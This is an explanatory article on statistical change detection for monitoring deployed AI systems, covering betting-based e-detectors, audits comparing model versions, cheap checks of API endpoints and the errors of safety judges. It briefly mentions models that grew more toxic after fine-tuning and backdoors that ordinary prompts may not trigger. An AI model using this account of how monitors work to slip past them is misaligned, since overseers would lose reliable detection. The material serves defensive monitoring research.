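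A single bet that starts at launch is also poor at detecting a late change because the bettor's wealth, like Wald's running sum, keeps shrinking while nothing has changed. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this by starting a new bet at every output with a fresh unit of wealth. The bet that starts when the change happens has no earlier losses to recover, and the operator doesn't need to know which bet that is.

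An e-detector combines these bets by adding up their wealth or taking the largest. When each bet uses the likelihood ratio, adding gives the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure and taking the largest gives the CUSUM. By the earlier argument for these two, raising an alarm when the wealth reaches ten million gives an average of at least ten million outputs before a false alarm. Shin and colleagues extend the argument to any bet that is fair or unfavourable under every baseline in the set the operator considers possible. The outputs don't have to be independent, and the baseline may drift within that set.

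They recommend adding rather than taking the maximum when the operator doesn't know the baseline well enough to simulate it. At the same alarm level, the sum raises an alarm at least as early as the maximum and still meets the guarantee. With a known baseline flag rate of 1% and an alarm level of log 10,000,000, the mean time to false alarm is about four billion outputs for the CUSUM and between ten and twenty million for the sum, because one flag can at most about double the sum. The sum detects a doubled flag rate after roughly 2,600 outputs, which is close to the 2,400 needed by a CUSUM whose alarm level the operator has tuned by simulation.

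Shin and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the average delay that holds at any false-alarm rate, for independent outputs after the change. Let A be the alarm level for the wealth, D the average growth in its logarithm per output after the change, and V the variance of that growth. The worst-case delay is then at most

log A / D + V / D² + 1.

This comes to about 4,750 outputs for the doubled flag rate and an A of ten million, and about 146 for the full scores in the running example.

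An operator who doesn't know the size of the change can average several e-detectors with different wagers, because the average is still an e-detector. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review of the field, the number of e-detectors needed depends on the alarm level and on how far the possible changes are from the baseline. Shin and colleagues let this number grow with the logarithm of the number of outputs, which limits the computation.

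In Shin and colleagues' main example, the scores are the Cleveland Cavaliers' points margins in each basketball game from 2010 to 2018. The operator wants to know when the average margin has risen from −1 or less to more than 1. Shin and colleagues assume only that no margin exceeds 80 points. When set to allow at most one false alarm per thousand games on average, or one in more than ten seasons, the monitor raises its alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

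An operator who wants the stricter guarantee can keep the restarting bets, but their initial wealth must add up to 1. For example, the bet that starts at output n could begin with 1/(n × (n + 1)). Later bets then start with less wealth and take longer to reach the alarm level, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the time of the change. The table uses the simple formula to compare the two guarantees for a rise in the flag rate from 1% to 2%.

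| When the change comes | At most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm | At most one false alarm per ten million outputs on average |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1,000 | 4,300 | 4,100 |
| Output 100,000 | 6,600 | 4,100 |
| Output 10,000,000 | 9,000 | 4,100 |

Huang and Veeravalli's rising alarm level has the same drawback. For a monitor that will run for years, it is usually better to accept an occasional false alarm, provided that someone can investigate it and restart the monitor. The stricter guarantee suits cases where a single alarm has irreversible consequences, such as the withdrawal of a product.

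### Detecting only harmful changes

A monitor that detects any change at all will also react to harmless ones. A chatbot may receive more questions about tax in spring without answering them any worse. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) therefore monitor the model's average loss, such as its error rate, and raise an alarm only if it increases by more than a chosen tolerance.

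Their method uses labelled examples from before deployment to calculate an upper limit on the old error rate. As the true answers to new cases arrive, it calculates a lower limit on the new error rate that stays valid however often the operator checks it. It raises an alarm when the new lower limit exceeds the old upper limit plus the tolerance. The operator splits the permitted chance of a false alarm between the two limits. The guarantee is the stricter kind, which bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The method assumes that the data are independent and the loss is bounded, and almost nothing else.

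In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 labelled examples from before the change, which left a margin of about 2.5 percentage points above the observed error rate, and added a tolerance of 5 points. The alarm therefore sounded only when the lower limit on the new error rate was at least about 7.5 points above the old observed rate. They ran the test 250 times, each time on up to 2,000 new cases in batches of 50. Limits based on betting detected harmful changes with the fewest cases, because they adapt to how much the losses vary.

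They also tested a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Of the distortions, only shifting the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest to a human eye. In photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest fog consistently hurt the performance of a classifier that outputs a set of possible labels. A monitor designed to detect any change in the images could have raised an alarm in the harmless cases too.

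Adding a tolerance slows detection. If the operator applies the same idea to flags, with a cautious baseline of 1.2% and a tolerance of 0.3 points, only a flag rate above 1.5% counts as harmful. After a rise to 2%, a bettor then needs about 3,900 outputs to reach a wealth of 20, compared with 1,330 without the tolerance.

If the error rate may drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas test its average since deployment, which can hide a late change. If a model behaves well for 100,000 outputs and its flag rate then doubles from 1% to 2%, the average takes about 43,000 more outputs to exceed 1.3%. They note that the operator can instead start a new test at every output and respond to the first alarm. If each test has a chance δ of ever raising a false alarm, the mean time to false alarm is at least 1/δ. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another change-detection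 method to the same problem and shows that the expected detection delay shrinks as the harm grows.

The true answers are often the hardest data to obtain. A bank may not learn for years whether a borrower will repay, and a company may never check most of a chatbot's answers. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to estimate how wrong the first one is on each case. They then flag the cases whose estimated error passes a cut-off and track the proportion flagged.

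Using a cut-off helps here. The earlier calculations assumed that the operator knew the score's distribution, so discarding the exact score could only lose evidence. Here the score is an estimated error, which can be the wrong size and still rank cases roughly correctly, and a flag depends only on the ranking. Amoukou and colleagues tested this on four datasets, including house prices and demand for shared bicycles. They created weak spots in the models by withholding part of the training data, such as 80% of the cases above the median of one feature, and later reintroduced those cases.

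The second models explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, but Amoukou and colleagues still found cut-offs at which fewer than 20% of flags were wrong on the original data. The flags covered 40% to 90% of the high-error cases, depending on how good the estimates were. On the shifted data, the share of wrong flags was almost always below 25% but sometimes reached 40%. Amoukou and colleagues report high power and controlled false alarms across several types of change, including natural changes over time and between places.

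The false-alarm guarantee depends on the share of all cases that are flagged despite a low error not rising, on average, above its original level. The operator can't check this without true answers. The method also reacts slowly if the second model misses many errors, because it compares the share of flagged cases with the original share of high-error ones. If 10% of cases originally have high errors, and the second model catches 40% of them and a fifth of its flags are wrong, the flagged share is only 5%. If the second model keeps catching 40% and wrongly flagged cases stay at 1% of all cases, the true share of high-error cases has to rise to about 22% before the flagged share passes 10%, even with no tolerance.

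*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests whether the average risk since deployment has risen too far, while limiting the chance of a false alarm.

### Letting the bettor choose the question

All these monitors need someone to decide in advance what to measure. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns this from the data. Before each new text or image arrives, the monitor estimates when and how the earlier ones changed, and trains a classifier to distinguish the newer ones from the older. It then bets that the next item will get a higher classifier score than usual, and an e-detector adds up the winnings.

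To set fair odds, the monitor needs the classifier's average score on unchanged data, an average that differs for each new classifier. Zhou and colleagues estimate it from a calibration set, a fixed collection of items from before the change that the bettor may not learn from. They prove that the mean time to false alarm meets its target as the calibration set grows. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 calibration items, they found a shortfall only with 10 items and a target of one false alarm per 10,000. They used 30 calibration items in their experiments.

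In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%. One bettor used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the reviews, and the questions soon turned to ambience. This bettor detected the change faster than the other bettors and every monitor with a fixed measure, except one that had been given the true direction of the change. A fixed monitor given a verbal description of ambience was surprisingly slow, because the description poorly matched the way the software represented the reviews.

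For comparison, with a target of one false alarm per 300 reviews, a bettor who knew the right question from the start, got perfect answers and chose the best stakes would need about 19 reviews by the simple formula. With the fixed stakes that Zhou and colleagues used, the same bettor would need about 37. An adaptive bettor also has to search for the question, and that search cost a median of $2.26 in language-model fees per stream of reviews.

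The bettors also detected changes in bird photographs, where the share of birds with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% or the share with white crowns from 30% to 95%. The most realistic test came from the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI system drafts clinical notes and doctors correct them. The supplier updated the system in February 2026 without explaining what changed. Zhou and colleagues monitored the doctors' corrections from the 60 days before and after the update. All the adaptive bettors detected the change substantially faster than the fixed monitors. Those that used numerical representations of the text did best, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the notes. The bettor with yes-or-no questions was slower, but its questions showed that doctors were now deleting less unnecessary material, which the hospital's staff found more useful.

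A target for the mean time to false alarm is an average over calibration sets as well as over time, so an operator with an unlucky set can get false alarms much sooner. Suppose a bettor always asks about ambience, and only 43% of the 30 calibration reviews mention it, although the true share is 52%. An error of this size, about one standard error, is common. The odds are then too generous, and with the fixed stakes the wealth grows by about 0.014 nats per review even when nothing has changed, so it would reach 10,000 after about 650 reviews.

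A small calibration set is much more dangerous when flags are rare. At a flag rate of 1%, there is a 74% chance that 30 calibration outputs contain no flags. The estimated baseline is then zero, so with the same fixed stakes, an unflagged output leaves the bettor's wealth unchanged and each flag increases it by half. Even with an alarm level of ten million, the monitor would raise a false alarm after fewer than 4,000 outputs on average.

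## Tests on language models, 2023 to 2026

In the best-known early attempt to show that a language model had changed, researchers asked the model the same questions on two dates and compared the answers, rather than using a sequential test.

### Two versions of ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. Users knew little about when OpenAI updated these models or what each update did. The questions covered mathematics, sensitive topics, opinion surveys, programming, medical exams and visual puzzles. Each task's main measure scored every answer yes or no, for example on whether it was correct or whether the code ran.

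The most widely reported result concerned prime numbers. According to Business Insider, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying them fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. But every number in this first test was prime, so a model could get full marks by always answering "prime". Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that roughly this had happened. In their own check, the March version nearly always guessed "prime", the June version nearly always guessed "composite", and neither could really tell primes from composites. They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had become less capable.

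Chen and colleagues later tested GPT-4 on 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, with an instruction to reason step by step. Accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version. The June version called almost every number composite, as Narayanan and Kapoor had found. The March version can't have been guessing "prime" every time, because that would score 50% on this test. Without the instruction to reason, however, it scored only 59.6%, so much of the fall came from the June version not following that instruction. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a model may keep an ability but need a different prompt to show it.

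The dispute is partly about what a binary score can measure. The table applies the simple formula to three ways of scoring GPT-4 on primes, using the usual alarm level of 16.1.

| What the test records | March | June | Nats per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, primes only | 97.6% | 2.4% | 3.5 | 5 |
| Correct answers, balanced set, told to reason | 84.0% | 51.1% | 0.29 | 55 |
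| Correct answers, balanced set, not told to reason | 59.6% | 51.0% | 0.015 | 1,070 |

The test that was by far the best at detecting a change in GPT-4's behaviour was also the worst measure of its ability. Five of its questions would have been enough to show that GPT-4 was behaving differently, but more questions of the same kind could not have shown whether it had become worse at mathematics.

Binary scores also mixed ability with formatting. In March, GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" first and then reason its way to the correct conclusion that the number was prime, which Chen and colleagues marked as wrong. In June it reasoned first, and its accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Programming answers counted as correct only if the code ran exactly as the model had written it and passed its tests. A correct program with a stray line of text around it would therefore fail like an incorrect one, and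 Chen and colleagues found more formatting mistakes from both models in June. Answer length, a graded measurement, was more informative about the cause. GPT-4's average answer on primes fell from 638 characters to 4 because it had stopped writing out its reasoning.

Models also change their answers without any update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that when Chen and colleagues asked the same version again, its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. The paper also reviews later studies of this kind and criticises them all for not stating how small a change they could measure. For a balanced test of 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 84%, the standard formula gives about 5 percentage points as the smallest drop that has an 80% chance of being detected at the 5% significance level.

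In one of the studies in that review, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. A provider can update a model without changing its name, so customers can't tell from the name whether they are still using the model they tested.

### Auditing two models with the same prompts

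Richter and colleagues designed their test for a developer who keeps adjusting a model, or a regulator who has certified one and can reach it only through its API, the interface that programs use to send it prompts. The auditor needs access to both the original model and the current one. Each prompt goes to both, and a scoring program rates both outputs between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ then converts each score to a number between −1/2 and 1/2, and the auditor updates the bettor's wealth by the rule

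new wealth = wealth × (1 + φ(original model's score) − φ(current model's score)) / e^ε.

The tolerance ε is the largest difference between the models that the auditor will ignore. If ε is 0 and the models behave identically, the two φ terms cancel on average and the bet is fair. After each batch of prompts, the auditor retrains φ on all the scores so far to find the conversion that would have made the wealth grow fastest. The auditor announces a difference when the wealth reaches 20, the level that limits false alarms to 5%.

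The distance between the two models is the largest gap in their average φ that any network of the permitted kind could produce. If this distance is within the tolerance ε, the wealth is multiplied on average by at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1, so the guarantee still holds.

For their main experiment, Richter and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on 50,000 unsafe answers. They saved ten versions during training and compared each with the original, using prompts known to elicit toxic text. They repeated each comparison 48 times with up to 2,000 prompts. The test detected even the version closest to the original in almost 80% of repeats, and versions that differed more took fewer prompts to detect.

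The false-alarm tests compared each model with itself, using different random seeds. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for the original Llama model, Gemma and Mistral. Nine of the ten altered versions of Llama had no false alarms, and the other had a rate of 8%. Each rate comes from only 24 repeats, so 8% means two false alarms. A test with a true rate of 5% would produce at least two about a third of the time. A run of 24 repeats without a false alarm is also compatible with a true rate above 10%, so the proof is a stronger reason to trust the 5% limit than these results are.

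Richter and colleagues also ran an ordinary two-sample test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, after every batch. It gave false alarms in 8.3% of repeats for two of the three models, while the betting test's rate never exceeded 4.2%. The difference is one false alarm in 24 repeats, but it is in the direction that optional stopping theory predicts.

### Choosing how much change to allow

A test with no tolerance will eventually detect any difference in the scores, including one from a harmless change of settings. Richter and colleagues therefore measured the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, such as a higher temperature, which makes the choice of words more random. They used this distance, 0.0038, as a strict tolerance. They then trained Llama 3 separately on five groups of ordinary tasks unrelated to safety, and the test detected a change in all five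 resulting models. All five were more toxic on average than the original. The one trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences was the most toxic, exceeding even a comparison model trained to refuse less.

A test with a wide tolerance can miss large differences. In a translation test, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the amount Llama 3's behaviour changed when its prompt included worked examples. For the 8B model this change was small, and the test needed only about 100 prompts to distinguish it from Aya-23-8B, a better translator. For Llama 3 70B, worked examples raised the average translation score from 0.079 to 0.121. Aya-23-35B scored 0.123 without examples, more than 50% higher than Llama's score without them. The test found no significant difference between these two models in up to 600 prompts, because the tolerance allowed a change of about that size.

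### What a cut-off would have cost the audit

The audit used graded scores from 2,000 prompts. Quantiser theory suggests how many more the auditor would have needed if it had recorded only whether each score passed a cut-off. For a small shift across all scores, if they are normally distributed, the best cut-off keeps 64% of the evidence, so the auditor would have needed about 3,100 prompts. A cut-off that flags 1% of the original model's outputs keeps about 7% of the evidence and would have required about 28,000 prompts.

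The real loss was probably smaller than that second figure. Toxicity scores aren't normally distributed, and training on unsafe answers may mostly add very toxic outputs, which a high cut-off detects well. Flags would also make φ much easier to learn, because the network would only have to learn one number, the size of the bet, whereas with graded scores it has to learn which parts of the scale have changed.

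With binary flags, the paired test gets evidence only from prompts on which the two models disagree, because the wealth stays the same when both outputs are flagged or neither is. If the flag rate has doubled from 1% to 2% and the two models' flags are independent, the models disagree on about 3% of prompts, and the best bet increases log wealth by an average of 0.0017 nats per prompt. The wealth then reaches 20 after about 1,740 prompts, compared with 765 for a bettor who knows the baseline exactly. The paired test also needs two outputs per prompt.

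In return, the auditor doesn't need to estimate a baseline, and a change in the prompts can't cause a false alarm because both models receive the same ones. The test also needs fewer prompts if the same prompts tend to get both models flagged. If the new model is flagged on every prompt where the old one is, plus another 1% of prompts, the old model is never flagged alone, and about 430 prompts are enough.

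The method compares two fixed models, so it does not replace a monitor of live traffic. Starting a new audit every week would bring back the problem of repeated testing. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test isn't designed to find backdoors, because ordinary prompts may never trigger them.

### Prompts on a knife edge

An outside customer usually can't keep the original model for comparison, and sending 2,000 prompts per check is expensive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cheaper way to tell whether an API still serves the same model. The method, B3IT, needs only the first token (a word or part of a word) of each answer.

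A language model gives each possible next token a number called a logit. It then picks a token at random, favouring those with higher logits, and the temperature T controls how strongly. If only two tokens are in contention and their logits differ by g, the leader's probability is

1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)).

At a temperature close to zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest logit, so most prompts give the same first token every time. For these prompts, a small change to the model shifts the logits slightly but doesn't change which token ranks first, so the customer sees no difference. If the top two logits are tied, however, each token appears half the time, and the slightest change puts one of them ahead. Chauvin and colleagues call prompts that produce these ties border inputs. The table shows what happens when a change in the model raises one of two tied logits by 0.01.

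| Temperature | Leader's share after the change | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.25% | 0.0000125 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.00125 |
| 0.01 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | over 99.99% | 0.69 |

The last figure, log 2, is the most evidence that the collapse of an even split can provide. It is about 177 times the evidence that one output provides about a doubling of the flag rate from 1% to 2%. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the detectability of almost any small change grows without limit if the top logits are tied and shrinks to zero if they aren't.

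Exact ties for the highest logit should almost never occur, because logits can take any value. But in practice computers round logits, and the servers' calculations vary slightly between requests, so near-ties behave like ties. To find border inputs, B3IT sends many very short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token. If two first tokens are equally likely, three requests will produce both of them 75% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular provider, and found at least one border input on 78% of them.

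B3IT then samples each border input 50 times as a reference. At every later check, it takes three samples from each of five border inputs and measures how far they are from the reference. Three samples from one prompt would be too few, because a prompt whose output splits evenly between two tokens gives the same token all three times in a quarter of checks. All five prompts would do so by chance in only about one check in a thousand.

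### What 23 days of monitoring found

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. With a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand per check, these roughly 1,200 checks would produce about one false alarm. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition.

The provider's records confirm one of the changes. Together AI, a company that hosts open models, had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B. Two other changes, in copies of DeepSeek-V3 at different providers, may be connected with a similar redirection that Together AI had announced a few days earlier. Chauvin and colleagues don't give a confirmed cause for the rest. They estimate that checking an endpoint every hour would cost $0.52 a year at the endpoints'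 average prices.

The accuracy tests used nine small open models, altered by known amounts through further training, deleting weights or adding noise. Accuracy was measured as the chance that a changed model gets a higher distance than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. B3IT scored 0.90, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at the prices of GPT-4.1, a more expensive model. It scored 0.87 after a single step of further training, the smallest amount tested.

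Other tests that use only the text of the outputs did worse. Model Equality Testing, which Gao and colleagues published in 2025, compares whole distributions of outputs. It reached 0.61 at a similar cost, and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. A test based on answers to multiple-choice questions was even less accurate. DailyBench ran a standard set of benchmarks on five APIs, but stopped after 40 days because of the cost. The one method that did slightly better than B3IT tracks the probabilities the model gives to its tokens, which most endpoints don't reveal. Text carries less information than these probabilities, just as flags carry less than scores, but well-chosen prompts make up for nearly all of the loss.

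### Any change or a harmful one

B3IT detects that something about the model or its servers has changed, and its sensitivity comes from prompts that have no meaning to a user. A retrained model, a compressed copy and a new version of the server software could all break the same ties. The result can't show whether answers have become more toxic, less accurate or better. The audit by Richter and colleagues scores a behaviour that someone cares about, so it can show how that behaviour has changed, but it may miss changes in other behaviours.

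The price difference between B3IT and a full audit is less surprising given that nearly every change to a model moves its logits, whereas a particular harm may appear in one output in a hundred. A customer could run B3IT every hour as a cheap check and run a full audit only after it finds a change. This would save money if changes are rare, but it would work badly with a provider that updates its servers every few days. It would also miss harm that arises without a change in the model, for example when users find a new way of asking.

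### Stopping an agent before it fails

E-valuator, Sadhuka and colleagues' method for stopping agents that are likely to fail, applies a sequential test within a single attempt. The test uses scores from a verifier, a model that estimates after each step the probability that the attempt will succeed. This is Wald's problem rather than change detection, because the attempt belongs from the start with either past successes or past failures.

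The simplest rule is to stop the agent if the verifier's estimate falls below a chosen level. The rule applies after every step, so even a successful attempt has many chances to get a low estimate and be stopped. Sadhuka and colleagues compared this rule with E-valuator on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, with a limit of 40% on the share of successful attempts stopped by mistake.

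| Method | Successful attempts stopped | Failing attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's estimate alone | 60% | 84% |
| Verifier's estimate, alarm level set on past successes | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The second method uses only the lowest estimate so far, while E-valuator uses the whole sequence. Both methods stay within the limit, but E-valuator stops more than twice as many failing attempts.

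A false alarm here wastes only one attempt, so a false-alarm limit of 40% is acceptable, though it would be far too high for a monitor of a running service. On MATH, a set of competition problems, E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. The other methods needed over 98% of the tokens for about the same accuracy. With a limit of 30%, E-valuator ended failing attempts after an average of 5.5 steps, compared with at least 6.8 for the others.

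Because attempts are so short, the information lost by keeping only flags would matter more here than in a service with 100,000 outputs a day. Suppose a verifier only passed or failed each step, and it failed 10% of steps in successful attempts and 40% in unsuccessful ones. Each step would provide about 0.31 nats of evidence if the steps were independent. A test with a 5% limit on false alarms would need about ten steps, and many attempts would be over by then.

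### Six weeks of faults at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains in unusual detail why the faults took so long to find.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, which made the answers worse. Deployments on 25 and 26 August introduced two more faults. One occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so an answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters. The other exposed an error in a compiler (a program that translates code for the chips) that sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. On 29 August, a routine change in how the system distributed traffic made the first fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected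 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Users began to complain in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. It corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after that fault began, and finished rolling out the fix on its own platform on 16 September. The second fault lasted eight days. The third lasted at least nine, and Anthropic didn't reverse the change for Opus 3, an older model, until 12 September. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public record of the incident, lists it as resolved on 17 September.

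Anthropic was already running benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and trying changes on small groups first. The evaluations didn't capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches a good answer. A test that records only whether the final answer is right would miss such mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, and when complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the routine traffic change.

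An invented example shows how much the first fault's small share of traffic mattered. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of normal answers as poor and 25% of answers from the wrong servers. A monitor with an alarm level of 16.1 would need the following numbers of outputs to raise an alarm, according to the simple formula.

| Outputs the monitor examines | Flag rate before | Flag rate after | Outputs needed |
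|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic, 0.8% misrouted | 5% | 5.16% | 600,000 |
| All traffic, 16% misrouted | 5% | 8.2% | 1,770 |
| Only the misrouted requests | 5% | 25% | 72 |

Between the first two rows, the share of misrouted requests rises 20-fold and the delay falls about 340-fold. Separating the traffic by type of server would help even more. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, 72 misrouted requests arrive among about 9,000, so a separate monitor would raise its alarm after a small fraction of the traffic that the combined one needs. The alarm level would have to rise slightly, as it does for any set of separate monitors.

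In a service with millions of users, even a change that takes 600,000 outputs to detect can be detected quickly if a classifier scores every output and the baseline is steady. Anthropic instead had complaints, which came from only some of the affected users and varied for other reasons. It writes that it "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations".

B3IT would probably have missed the first fault too. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a check of 15 requests has only an 11% chance of including at least one of them, and a single odd token is hard to distinguish from random variation. B3IT's method also assumes that the whole endpoint changes at once. The fault affected users unevenly, because once a request in a conversation had gone to a wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during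 this period.

The fault that produced foreign characters would have been the easiest to catch with flags, because a flag for unexpected characters would almost never appear in normal answers. If its rate rose from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, a monitor would need about 4,500 outputs, with four or five flags among them, to detect the change. Anthropic has since added tests for such characters to its deployment process. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and had developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones.

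## Imperfect judges, dependent outputs and false alarms in practice

A program can recognise a Thai character in an English answer without error. But most of what operators want to flag, such as harmful advice or a wrong answer, needs a judge, which may be a small classifier or a large language model with written instructions. Judges make mistakes, and the delays calculated so far are based on flags rather than on bad outputs.

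### What a judge's mistakes do to the flag rate

Two numbers describe a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. The hit rate is the share of bad outputs that it flags, and the false-flag rate is the share of good outputs that it flags. If b is the share of outputs that are bad, then

flag rate = false-flag rate + (hit rate − false-flag rate) × b.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this formula to convert a limit on a model's true failure rate into a limit on its flag rate. In a change monitor, any change in b changes the flag rate by that amount multiplied by (hit rate − false-flag rate). If the two rates are equal, the flags contain no information about bad outputs.

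Suppose bad outputs rise from 1 to 2 in 1,000. The table uses the usual limit of one false alarm per ten million outputs.

| Judge | Flag rate before | Flag rate after | Delay by log T / D | Corrected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.100% | 0.200% | 42,000 | 18,000 |
| 80% hit rate, no false flags | 0.080% | 0.160% | 52,000 | 22,000 |
| 100% hit rate, 1% false flags | 1.099% | 1.198% | 368,000 | 116,000 |
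| 80% hit rate, 1% false flags | 1.079% | 1.158% | 565,000 | 163,000 |

Missing a fifth of the bad outputs adds a quarter to the delay. Flagging one good output in a hundred multiplies the delay by about nine under the simple formula, or six after correction. False alarms have the larger effect because good outputs are much more common than bad ones. In 100,000 outputs before the change, the judge in the last row flags 80 bad outputs and 999 good ones. After the change, it flags 160 bad and 998 good. The total number of flags rises by 79, and the standard deviation of that total is about 33. A perfect judge's total rises from 100 to 200, with a standard deviation of 10 before the change.

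If reviewers already read every flagged output and reliably reject the false flags, the operator can recover most of this loss by running the CUSUM on the confirmed flags (the second row of the table). By the simple formula, the reviewers would read about 600 flagged outputs between the change and the alarm.

### How good real judges are

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, measured the errors of Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier Meta released in 2024. On a test set where about a fifth of the items were unsafe, it had a hit rate of 76% and a false-flag rate of 4.7%. At those rates, detecting the rise from 1 to 2 bad outputs in 1,000 would take about 2.9 million outputs by the simple formula and about 560,000 after correction. Across three classifiers and two datasets, the false-flag rate ranged from 0.5% to 12%. Ordinary traffic probably contains fewer borderline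 cases than a safety dataset, so false flags may be rarer in practice.

These figures also depend on the judge used to decide what counts as unsafe. Sandoval and Topcu used another language model, GPT-5-Nano, which applied a written policy. On WildGuardMix, the dataset behind the Llama-Guard-3 figures, GPT-5-Nano agreed with human annotators on 93% of items. Llama-Guard-3 agreed with the human annotators on 95% of items and with GPT-5-Nano on 92%, so its measured error rate rises from 5% to 8% when GPT-5-Nano replaces the annotators as the reference.

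An operator who wants to know the true share of bad outputs has to estimate the judge's error rates from examples that people have labelled. Feng and colleagues work out when it is better to use those labels to calibrate a judge, which then rates a very large sample, than to count the failures among the labelled examples. Using the judge is better if it is accurate enough, but the accuracy required depends on the failure rate.

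When failures are rare, a judge must be very accurate to improve on a direct count of labelled failures. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is bad and the operator has 10,000 labelled examples. Counting the bad ones directly estimates the failure rate with a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. If the operator instead uses those examples to calibrate a judge that catches 80% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, the standard error is about 0.13 points, however many outputs the judge then rates. This is because any error in the estimated false-flag rate causes an error of similar size in the estimated failure rate. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may be less precise for rare failures, but the gap here is wide.

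A change monitor doesn't have this problem because it compares the judge's flags with the same judge's earlier flags. The operator doesn't need to know either error rate, but both rates have to stay the same.

### When the judge or the users change

If the false-flag rate of the judge in the last row of the table rises from 1% to 1.08%, the flag rate rises by the same amount as when bad outputs double. The flags alone cannot distinguish these two changes. Many judges are language models behind an API, so they too can change without notice.

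The flag rate can also rise without any change in the judge. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for cases where a fixed judge comes to agree less with human evaluators because users, policies or the mix of cases have changed. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 3% of medical answers and 1% of all others. If medical questions grow from 10% to 14% of traffic, the flag rate rises by 0.08 percentage points, which again looks like a doubling of bad outputs.

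*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tests a way to tell whether the judge or the system has changed. The operator keeps a set of old outputs with human labels, called anchors, and has the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. The system can't alter these outputs, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed. One betting test monitors the live scores for a fall, and another tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels on the anchors. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the live-score test, or within a set number of outputs after it, the operator attributes the change to the judge.

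Li ran this on two datasets, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries. Each stream had 1,200 items with a change after the first 300, and Li repeated each condition 60 times. In the first trial, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and gave slightly higher scores on almost every measure. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five items, the anchor test detected the replacement in all 60 runs on the chatbot answers and 50 of the 60 on the summaries. This was an easy test of attribution because the main monitor reacts only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge can't set it off.

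The harder trial used the same judge with instructions to mark more strictly, so a healthy system appeared to get worse. In half of the 120 runs on each dataset, the system also got worse at the same time. With a margin of 300 items, the method correctly reported a changed judge in 110 runs on the first dataset and all 120 on the second. The method's accuracy depends heavily on the number of anchors. In a similar trial with an artificial shift in scores, a narrower margin and only 50 anchors, rescored once every 20 items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 98 of 120 runs on one dataset and 112 of 120 on the other, because the main monitor raised its alarm long before the anchor test had enough evidence.

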